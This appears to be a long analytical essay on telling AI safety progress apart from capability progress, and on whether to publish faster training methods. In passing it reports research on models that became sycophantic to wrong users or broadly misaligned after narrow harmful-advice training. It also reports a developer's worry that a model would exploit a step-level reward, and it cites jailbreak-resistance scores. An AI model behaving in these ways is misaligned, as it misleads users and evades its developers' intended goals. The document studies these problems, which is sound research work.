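The analysis uses the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a benchmark matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Each column is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.

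They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *p* is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the capability score of model *i* is:

capability score*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *Bᵢⱼ pⱼ*

This single score explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' results and, in a separate analysis, 78.3 per cent of the variance for 27 base models, which have had no training as chatbots. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion weights to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

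Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety test, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. If *dᵢ* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages and call anything below 40 per cent low. Their capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

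| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | quality of answers in conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| ANLI | reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | language tasks with typing errors and other alterations | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9% |
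| Human-written jailbreaks | resistance to prompts that try to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| GCG | resistance to text suffixes found by a gradient-based search | −28.4% |
| PGD | resistance to small pixel changes found from gradients | −41.8% |

For the two image tests, ImageNet accuracy takes the place of the capability score.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of alignment with human preferences, but they behave much like capability tests. So does ImageNet-A, the closest of the three to a test of distribution shift. A method that raises accuracy on ImageNet-A may be very useful, but that result alone is poor evidence of differential safety progress. The same caution applies to AdvGLUE, a text benchmark. Its correlation with general capability is 65.5 per cent, slightly higher than the 61.7 per cent for the same tasks without its alterations to the text. Muon's better performance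 on text with typing errors, described earlier, therefore probably counts as a gain in capability.

Resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve with capability, which makes it a better candidate for a safety metric, but the negative correlations need careful interpretation. Developers gave their chat models different amounts of refusal training, which affects the correlation. The PGD result comes from image models that all received adversarial training, at various strengths, and stronger adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy.

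The percentages are also fairly rough. With 26 models, a correlation of 62 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 80 per cent, even when models from the same family are treated as independent. All the chat models were open models from 2023 and 2024, so newer systems trained to reason at length might give different results.

Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety tests with training compute. A faster optimiser with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4 lets a developer train as if with 1.4 times the compute. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 79.8 per cent with compute, so they would probably rise. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse with compute (−66.8 per cent), as did a safety score based on how little a model knows about dangerous biology (−91.1 per cent). An optimiser's author could therefore report a safety gain or a safety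 loss, depending on which test they chose.

### Judging a test and judging a method

A correlation between safety and capability scores across models describes the safety test, but it can't show how a particular training method affects either score. One method might improve MT-Bench answers without changing any capability score. Another might improve both jailbreak resistance and mathematical ability, despite the negative correlation across models. Only a controlled comparison using the same model, data and compute can distinguish these cases.

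The Brier score shows the difference well. It measures how far a model's stated confidence *c* is from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *p* is the share of right answers among those given with confidence *c*, the score splits into two averages:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that falls as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for the square root of the calibration term alone. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration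 methods on a single model, where accuracy stays the same.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such controls. They note that researchers studying damaged images at first used metrics that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later drifted towards ones that didn't. They prefer safety tests designed to separate safety from general capability. An assessor can do both by choosing a safety test that correlates weakly with general capability and then running the controlled comparison on it.

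### A worked example with two methods

Two hypothetical methods improve a chatbot's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Method R extends only refusals, so the chatbot turns down harmful requests in more languages and codes. Method G makes the chatbot better at everything in those languages and codes. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column is based on the assumption that when the chatbot complies with a harmful request, it answers correctly as often as it does with harmless ones.

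| Training | Refuses harmful requests in unfamiliar forms | Accuracy on harmless questions in unfamiliar forms | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Harmful requests that get a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Ordinary, double compute | 46% | 58% | 63% | 31% |
| Method R | 70% | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Method G | 55% | 70% | 64% | 32% |

Both methods improve safety as measured by refusal rate. R also halves the share of harmful requests that get a correct answer, but G slightly increases it, because the chatbot trained with G gives better answers when it complies, even though it refuses more often. On a single out-of-distribution test of 20 per cent harmful requests, where refusing counts as correct, and 80 per cent harmless questions, G scores 67 per cent and R scores 54 per cent. Someone who looked only at this combined score would prefer G.

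The result also depends on how the assessor measures capability. In the first two rows, refusal rises by 6 points as accuracy in unfamiliar forms rises by 8. This trend is crude, since a real one would need many more than two models. On this trend, G's extra 20 points of accuracy should bring 15 points of refusal. They do, so G's differential progress is zero. But if the assessor measures capability by ordinary questions, the trend is 6 points of refusal for 3 of accuracy. G's extra 4 points would then be expected to bring only 8 points of refusal, and the method appears to have made 7 points of differential progress. The first measure is better here because G's main effect is on unfamiliar forms.

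Suppose that G, like sharpness-aware minimisation, computes two gradients per step and so doubles the compute. The fair comparison is then with the second row. G's gain in refusals falls from 15 points to 9, and its gain in accuracy on harmless questions in unfamiliar forms falls from 20 to 12. Its differential progress by that measure is still zero, because a 12-point gain in accuracy predicts a 9-point gain in refusals.

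A new optimiser that trained twice as fast would produce the second row's results with the compute used for the first, so its author could claim a 6-point gain in refusal at equal compute. The gain would disappear if the assessor instead stopped both runs at the same loss. Both comparisons are worth making, because the one at equal compute shows what a developer would get from the method, while the one at equal loss shows whether it has any effect on safety apart from speed.

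Method R has real counterparts. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Llama model (1 billion weights) that often gave in to harmful prompts about particular demographic groups. The experimenters trained it on pairs of responses, one a refusal and the other a harmful answer, but left out every example about Native Americans. Its rate of successful defence on about 2,000 prompts about that group still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. To place this result on the plot, an assessor would also need to know how training changed the model's ordinary abilities and its rate of refusing harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score 100 per cent.

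### Process supervision

Some methods are hard to classify because researchers propose them for safety but test them on capability. Process supervision, for example, rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the right final answer. The safety argument for process supervision is that a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways its developers wouldn't approve of. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now obsolete.

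Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared process supervision with outcome supervision on school mathematics. Outcome supervision produced about as many right final answers with fewer labels, but to get sound reasoning they needed process supervision or a learned reward that imitated it. Their best results cut the rate of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7, and the rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0 to 3.4. The rate of faulty reasoning is closer to a safety metric, and its much larger improvement suggests some differential progress, but only if the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answers.

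*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports a larger gain in accuracy. One language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the reward model, picked the best. On 500 competition-level problems, with up to 1,860 solutions each, a reward model trained on individual steps picked a correct answer 78.2 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers. On 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9 and 63.8 per cent. The two reward models had different training sets, but training on steps also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

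By the two-step procedure, these results all belong on the capability axis. Ren and colleagues include accuracy in mathematics in their capability score, and they complain that "scalable oversight", research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, increasingly refers to process-based feedback and better mathematics. Process supervision may still be good for safety, but a higher mathematics score can't show that. A suitable experiment would take two models with the same final accuracy and compare how often each reaches its answers by steps the developers had forbidden.

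### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Weak-to-strong generalisation raises a similar difficulty. People may one day have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) created a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weaker one. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

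PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the PGR is 15/30, or 50 per cent.

On a set of ordinary language tasks, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 25 per cent when the difference between supervisor and student was largest. Changing the loss to let the student keep confident answers that disagreed with its supervisor raised the PGR to nearly 80 per cent. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, plain training usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. That task is much closer to how developers align chatbots, so the method did best where its gain was hardest to distinguish from a gain in ordinary capability.

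A high PGR means that a developer can use poor labels to get more of the strong model's existing ability, not that the model has learned anything beyond its ceiling. This is commercially valuable whether or not the task concerns safety. An assessor could measure the PGR separately for harmless skills and for a behaviour such as admitting mistakes. If it rose from 25 to 80 per cent for the harmless skills but stayed at 10 per cent for admitting mistakes, the method would mainly be a cheaper way to train useful models.

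In the more recent *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li point out that some weak labels harm the strong model, and propose using weak supervision only for selected examples. Better label selection would help with almost any task, so it would still be hard to tell how far an improvement is a gain in safety rather than in general capability.

### Selective generalisation

Selective generalisation comes closest to making the comparison part of the method's aim. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model apply a useful skill in new situations without spreading misbehaviour to them. They scored how well the model did on the training task, how well the skill carried over to other tasks, and how well the model behaved in other situations, so that gains in skill would not hide a failure of behaviour.

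Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. Training improved the model's mathematics, even on remainder problems, which were not in the data. It also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted this as sycophancy only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, to exclude cases where it didn't know the answer.

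The other experiment used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, was trained on harmful medical advice. Giving bad medical advice was treated as the skill to be learned, and the aim was to stop the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects. This gives a controlled test of whether training can confine a behaviour to one area.

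In both experiments they had only a small set of examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter the size of the training data. For the medical case it was about 300 examples. Mixing them into the training data did not prevent the misbehaviour from spreading. Giving them more weight helped but reduced performance on the task. A better approach added a penalty to the loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + *β* × average of KL( new model ‖ original model ) on the examples of good behaviour

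KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The penalty is zero if the new model gives the same probabilities as the original on these examples, and *β* sets its strength. In the medical experiment, this penalty and a method based on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs of the seven methods tested. In the mathematics experiment, the best result came from gradient projection, which removes from each task gradient *g*_T the part that lies along the gradient *g*_A for good behaviour:

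*g* = *g*_T − ( *g*_T · *g*_A / ‖*g*_A‖² ) *g*_A

If *g*_T is (3, 4) and *g*_A is (1, 0), the program passes (0, 4) to the optimiser. To a first approximation, a small step in that direction leaves the loss on the examples of good behaviour unchanged. The ranking on mathematics is uncertain because the results varied widely between six repeated runs. A trade-off between skill and behaviour remained in both experiments.

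Examples cured the sycophancy about greatest common divisors only when they covered the same kind of problem; corrections of false claims about capital cities did not cure it. An assessor therefore can't assume that a safety gain will extend as far as the skill does.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, question the apparent success of the KL penalty. If the wanted behaviour is narrow, such as bad advice confined to medicine, a method that prevents all broad changes will look excellent. But developers usually want skills to spread. The researchers therefore paired a wanted trait that should spread with an unwanted one that shouldn't, in nine set-ups across five model families. In one, the training data contained dangerous advice on extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

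The KL penalty now did worst overall of the four existing methods, even though Riché and colleagues picked its best strength for each set-up. They applied the penalty to neutral text instead of examples of good behaviour, so this is not an exact repeat of the earlier experiments. Still, a change of capability metric reversed the verdict on almost the same method.

Their own method first trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, to show only the unwanted trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while training a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Versions of this method gave the best average trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better they were. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed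 less of the unwanted one.

The length of training also complicates the comparison. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment altogether while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. With medical data, however, the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. A method that speeds convergence could reach the harmful stage in fewer steps, so comparing methods at equal steps might make it look less safe than it is. Comparing models at equal task performance avoids this problem.

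Other work tries to directly influence which values a model generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, a statement of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the Model Spec in the documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests where models act as agents. Because it targets values rather than skills, it is a more promising candidate for model B's position than a general gain in OOD accuracy.

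### The negative alignment tax

A developer may decline to use even a clear safety improvement if it makes the product worse. Making a model safer or better aligned still commonly reduces its general capability, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can make models lose knowledge and ability in reasoning, code and mathematics. *DEFT* (2026) also found that general performance fell overall after alignment training, mainly in reasoning, although one version of its own method improved performance.

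The size of the trade-off between safety and capability depends partly on the training technique. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) argues that the trade-off arises because ordinary fine-tuning does not separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect the task. Its method matched or improved task accuracy in 87 per cent of benchmark cases while preserving safe behaviour. The trade-off can return, according to the paper, when the task itself conflicts with the model's safety training.

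If a method makes a model both safer and more capable, its alignment tax is negative. Lightman and colleagues claimed this for process supervision and hoped it would encourage adoption. Some alignment researchers build a broader strategy on the idea. Because developers compete, they may skip a safety measure that lowers performance by 5 per cent, but they will readily adopt one that raises it by 5 per cent. If the most capable way to build AI were also the safest, competition would encourage developers to use safe methods instead of discouraging them. On this view, an assessor who counts every capability gain against a method will reject the safety methods that developers are most likely to use.

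Critics answer that developers would have adopted a profitable method anyway, so a safety researcher who promotes it mainly makes the capability gain happen sooner. The argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, is largely about this timing. Critics also point out that a gain in capability doesn't by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI.

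Developers may also reject a safety method that has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves capability as well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the report on the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1*, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step and to judge whether one was correct, and expected the model to learn to exploit the reward. It rewarded mainly final answers instead. Process supervision had beaten outcome supervision in OpenAI's experiment, but DeepSeek, which had a different training method and a large budget, did not find it worthwhile.

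The case for a negative alignment tax is strongest when developers can't get the capability gain without the safety gain. Suppose a training method raises accuracy by 5 points and also makes a model admit its mistakes more often. If removing the part that produces the admissions also loses the 5 points, every developer who wants the accuracy will get the honesty too. A faster optimiser has no such link, because a competitor can use all the saved compute to train a larger model.

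## Estimating what publication would change

Once a faster optimiser is public, any developer can use it, including one who does little about safety. How much this matters depends on what developers would do with the method, and on what they would have done without it. The argument for withholding a method has five premises:

1. The method works at the scale of the largest models.
2. Developers who can build such models would adopt it.
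3. They would not soon find it themselves.
4. Reaching a given level of capability earlier raises the risk of harm.
5. Withholding the method costs less than it saves.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If an assessor judged each one 70 per cent likely, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. That could still justify withholding a method if the possible harm were very large and little would be lost by not publishing. But showing that a method speeds up training establishes at most the first premise.

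### Reaching large models

Most claimed speed-ups fail to satisfy one of the first two premises, though Muon satisfied both within about nine months. An assessor can estimate a new method's chance of transfer from its test results. That chance might be a few per cent for a speed-up seen only on modular addition, and well over half for one that held across models with 100 million to several billion weights.

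Safety research can also spread indirectly, when somebody else turns one of its ideas into a method. The most discussed example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They argued that this mechanism explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding to design a new architecture, H3, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

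H3 is a state space model, which uses a running memory instead of attention. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the compute the model needs, but it quadruples the compute needed for attention, which compares every token with every other. But state space models were poor at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small two-layer models two puzzles based on the work on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and had to answer "2".

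| Model | Token after the marker | Value paired with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

H3 combines two memories:

output = *Q* ⊙ long memory( short memory(*K*) ⊙ *V* )

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The short memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can hold information for the whole text. When "2" arrives in the example, the short memory still contains "a", so the inner multiplication stores "2" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the "2".

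The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With 125 million weights and 50 billion training tokens, the transformer reached 20.6, H3 21.0, and the two earlier state space models 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid that used attention in two layers and H3 in the rest reached 19.6, which corresponds to a loss about 0.05 lower than the transformer's.

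Interpretability contributed little to this last result, however. A hybrid of attention and Gated State Spaces reached 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had done barely better than chance on the marker puzzle. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, and H3's design lowered the loss by only a further 0.01. Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights, which beat public transformers of similar size and generated text up to 2.4 times faster. They did not train their own transformers at the larger sizes, so the gain in quality there is less certain.

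### Whether H3 mattered later

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, presented the H3 architecture as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author still doubted that H3 would become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter added that other papers had credited interpretability with improvements, but none of these improvements, as far as the commenter knew, had lasted as models grew.

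That assessment looks less secure now. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer and let the current token control what the memory keeps. They used the induction-heads puzzle again to guide and test the design. Their 3-billion-weight model matched transformers twice its size. Nvidia has since built a series of hybrids from Mamba and transformer layers. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) lists three of them, and *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) cites a fourth, Nemotron 3 Super (2026). A line of work that included H3 has therefore reached a large developer about three years after the original paper.

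It is harder to say how much of this depended on interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites H3 as a case where the discovery of induction heads led to better models. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls H3 the first model to close most of the gap with attention. But it also traces later high-speed code for state space models to FlashConv, the software Fu and colleagues wrote to run H3 efficiently, and that software came from knowledge of chips and signal processing. Researchers also already had one of the two tests, the puzzle with paired letters and numbers, from a 2016 paper on a different kind of network, though the work on induction heads gave them a better reason to think the test mattered for language.

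H3 therefore supports the premises about scale and adoption better than the premise about rediscovery. Nobody knows how long the designers of state space models would have taken to notice the weakness in recall without the interpretability paper. They were already looking for why their models fell behind, which suggests a delay of months rather than many years.

### Human feedback and the question of who else would have done it

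The argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is mostly about rediscovery. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model produce answers that the second rates highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his decision to work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

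Christiano argues that researchers needed a basic way of training on human judgements before they could work on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose actions people can't easily evaluate. He thinks developing RLHF did little to speed up AI progress. RLHF made little commercial difference at first, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and by the time it mattered, other people would have developed it. He also thinks safety research in general has little effect on the pace of progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

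A critic in the comments disputed both the size of the effect and whether it was inevitable. ChatGPT had just become hugely successful, and the critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. In the year and a half or so between the two, no other capabilities-focused developer had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from the same team. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and much better than the public expected of a language model. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have held back if somebody had warned him.

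When estimating the chance of rediscovery, an assessor should count a second team that would have done the same work only if the argument for withholding would not also have stopped that team. The assessor should therefore look for teams with different motives and no close connection to the author.

The critic later cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which was released in early 2023 and insulted and threatened some users, as a natural experiment. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a sellable product. Others answered that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since older models without RLHF had avoided some of its faults. The evidence is weak because it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

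The two sides put numbers on their disagreement in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, against total AI investment of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 per cent and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone.

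Christiano's defence of RLHF is weaker when applied to an optimiser. He argues that RLHF makes AI more useful without adding much to the abilities most relevant to risk, but faster training improves those abilities as much as any others. Someone who publishes an optimiser also can't say that the work wasn't meant to speed anything up. But the argument that others would have done the work anyway may be stronger for an optimiser, because large companies have an obvious reason to look for one.

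### How long until someone else finds it

Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it must have been neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a great deal and is the main effect of most science. Publishing an inevitable method can therefore still do harm, but both the harm and the benefit are limited to what comes from having the method sooner. If others would have found it in six months, publication gives safety researchers only six months' extra use of it.

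Muon's history shows how difficult the delay is to estimate. Muon appeared nine years after the early work on orthogonalised gradients, but Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob reached the same basic operation by another route within about a year of Muon's release. Muon was already well known when they wrote, so this doesn't prove independent discovery, though it suggests that more than one route led to the idea.

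An assessor can look for such near misses and count the groups working close to the idea. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 3 per cent chance of finding the method in any month. The chance that at least one finds it is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent a month, so the average wait is just under four months. This estimate can be wrong because companies keep some of their methods secret. A large developer may already have the method, in which case publication would help its competitors but not the developer itself.

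### Converting a gain into months

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) becomes an amount of time if an assessor knows how quickly developers would have got the same improvement from ordinary progress. Effective compute is the compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows by a factor of *G* each year in the largest runs, a method is worth:

months = 12 × ln(CEG) / ln(*G*)

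If better hardware and higher spending increase compute 5-fold a year, and better algorithms make it 3 times as effective each year, *G* is 15. A CEG of 2 is then worth 12 × 0.693/2.708, or about 3.1 months, and a CEG of 1.1 is worth about 0.4 months.

These growth rates are round assumptions, and the one for algorithms is especially uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold, spread evenly over the eleven years to 2023, is only about 2.1-fold a year, which would make *G* about 10.5. If progress has since become much faster, *G* might be 30. The answer doesn't change very much between these values, because the formula uses the logarithm of *G*.

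| CEG | Months if *G* = 10.5 | Months if *G* = 15 | Months if *G* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The faster effective compute grows, the less time a method saves, because developers would have reached the same level sooner without it. The CEG in the first column is the gain over what large developers already use, not over AdamW.

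We can also use the formula to check the guesses about ChatGPT. If investment and compute rise together, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent equals about three to seven days of progress when *G* is 15. This is a little below Christiano's guess of one to two weeks for the same increase, and far below the critic's 8 to 16 weeks. To defend the higher figure, the critic has to rely on effects the formula leaves out, such as a race between Google and Microsoft.

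The figures in the table apply only if the method works at scale and developers adopt it. If the method has a 30 per cent chance of working at scale, and developers have a 50 per cent chance of adopting it if it does, the combined chance is 15 per cent. With *G* at 15, the expected effect is then about 14 days for a CEG of 2, 7 days for 1.4 and 2 days for 1.1.

Rediscovery reduces the effect further. Suppose a method with a CEG of 2 certainly works and developers adopt it at once. If the author withholds it, others find it in month 6. The table covers three levels of capability, which developers would reach in months 5, 8 and 24 without the method.

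| Arrival without the method | Arrival if published now | Arrival if withheld and found in month 6 | Time gained by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | Month 1.9 | Month 5 | 3.1 months |
| Month 8 | Month 4.9 | Month 6 | 1.1 months |
| Month 24 | Month 20.9 | Month 20.9 | None |

Publication does not affect the third level, because by then developers have the method either way. In this simple model, withholding the method delays a dangerous level of capability only if developers would reach that level before, or soon after, somebody rediscovers the method. Withholding therefore achieves much more if dangerous systems are six months away than if they are ten years away.

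Some effects could last longer. An earlier model might attract investment, draw in new competitors or speed up the research that produces the next model. The critics of RLHF worried most about these effects. The size of such effects is very hard to measure, but they probably matter more for a method that makes a popular product possible than for one that makes an existing kind of training run somewhat cheaper.

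A single method also contributes only part of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, that equals a little over three methods a year, each with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.4. Withholding one slows progress slightly, and several researchers each withholding one could slow it noticeably, but only if others do not soon find the same methods.

### Automated search for training methods

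AI agents may now be shortening the time it would take others to discover an unpublished method independently. In May 2026, Prime Intellect described how two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT contest. The agents had to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimiser and related settings, while the model, data and architecture stayed fixed.

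The best agent run took 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. Even if that saving carried over fully to large models, it would be worth less than three days at the growth rate of 15. But the search was cheap. It used about 14,000 H200 hours, which would cost roughly $35,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, and the agents ran on computers that would otherwise have stood idle. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

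Prime Intellect also ran a stage in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record depended heavily on published human work, including a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon. One agent found Contra-Muon in a public repository, but only because staff had restarted the agent. Neither agent reliably checked for new public ideas once a run had begun. Codex took about 74 hours to go from testing one variant of Muon to testing another that does nearly the same thing at a different point in the update.

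The agents also missed real gains because they sometimes made the common mistake of trying a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, then dropping it when it did badly. They dismissed SOAP early, but the run that finally set the record used a form of it. Prime Intellect describes its set-up as rough and its results as a lower bound, and developers have released stronger models since May.

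The largest developers report rapid automation of their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by its own models. OpenAI said the same month in "Research acceleration" that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies are assessing themselves, and neither figure measures how often their agents discover a training method that people had missed.

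This suggests that withholding is becoming less useful. In the earlier example, if agents double each group's monthly chance of finding a method from 3 to 6 per cent, the average wait falls from just under four months to about two. Keeping a new setting or a combination of known methods secret may delay others by only a few weeks.

The evidence also supports the opposite inference, because Prime Intellect's agents needed published ideas to build on. Suppose that people would take 12 months to rediscover a new idea, and that developers used to take nine months to adopt a published one. If agents cut adoption to three months but don't speed up rediscovery, publication still lets developers use the idea 12 months sooner than they otherwise would, and this lead begins six months earlier than before.

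The effect of publication depends on the method. Agents can already search through settings, schedules and combinations, so someone would probably find a method of that kind soon even if it weren't published. A new principle may take much longer to find, and publishing one now would have faster consequences than publishing Muon did. The time needed to find new principles could shorten quickly if agents get better at producing ideas, and outsiders might not notice for some time if this happened first inside a large company.

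### Does earlier capability raise the risk?

The case for the fourth premise is that faster progress leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar view in their 2026 calls to pace development. Christiano's main objection is that a delay now may cause faster progress later. If people avoid a useful technique, they underestimate what AI can do, spend less on it, and then catch up abruptly when they discover their mistake. He also expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they have systems that are close to dangerous, so extra time is worth less before that point.

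A commenter replied that developers could also decide not to rush later. Advanced AI would help careless developers as well as careful ones, so waiting for better systems to assist with safety research is risky too. Christiano's point about early and late time seems right, but it may now favour caution, because dangerous systems might be close and the delay from withholding would then fall in the period he considers most valuable.

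His argument about sudden catching up also applies less well to optimisers. He says he would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because higher spending leaves less room for a sudden increase. A method with a CEG of 2 halves the cost of such a training run, which brings it closer to the outcome he wants to avoid. But if many researchers kept such methods secret and one company then found several of them at once, its progress could be more sudden than if everyone had adopted them one by one.

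### What withholding costs

Withholding a method has drawbacks even when it keeps the method from spreading. Safety researchers can't use the method, nobody outside the group checks the result, and other groups waste time on the same problem. In the discussion of H3, one interpretability researcher argued that barriers to publishing would damage a young academic field, and that this damage outweighed some help to capabilities. The researcher also thought that junior people worry too much, since a first project is unlikely to have much effect in either direction.

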